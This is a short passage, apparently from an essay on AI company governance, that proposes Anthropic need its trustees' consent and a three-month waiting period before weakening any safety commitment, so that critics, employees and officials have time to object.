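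A smaller change would address what happened in February more directly. Anthropic could require the trustees' consent before it weakens a safety commitment, and wait three months before the weaker version takes effect. This would be almost no burden in normal times. Critics, employees and officials would have time to object, and trustees who agreed to the change would have to defend it under their own names.
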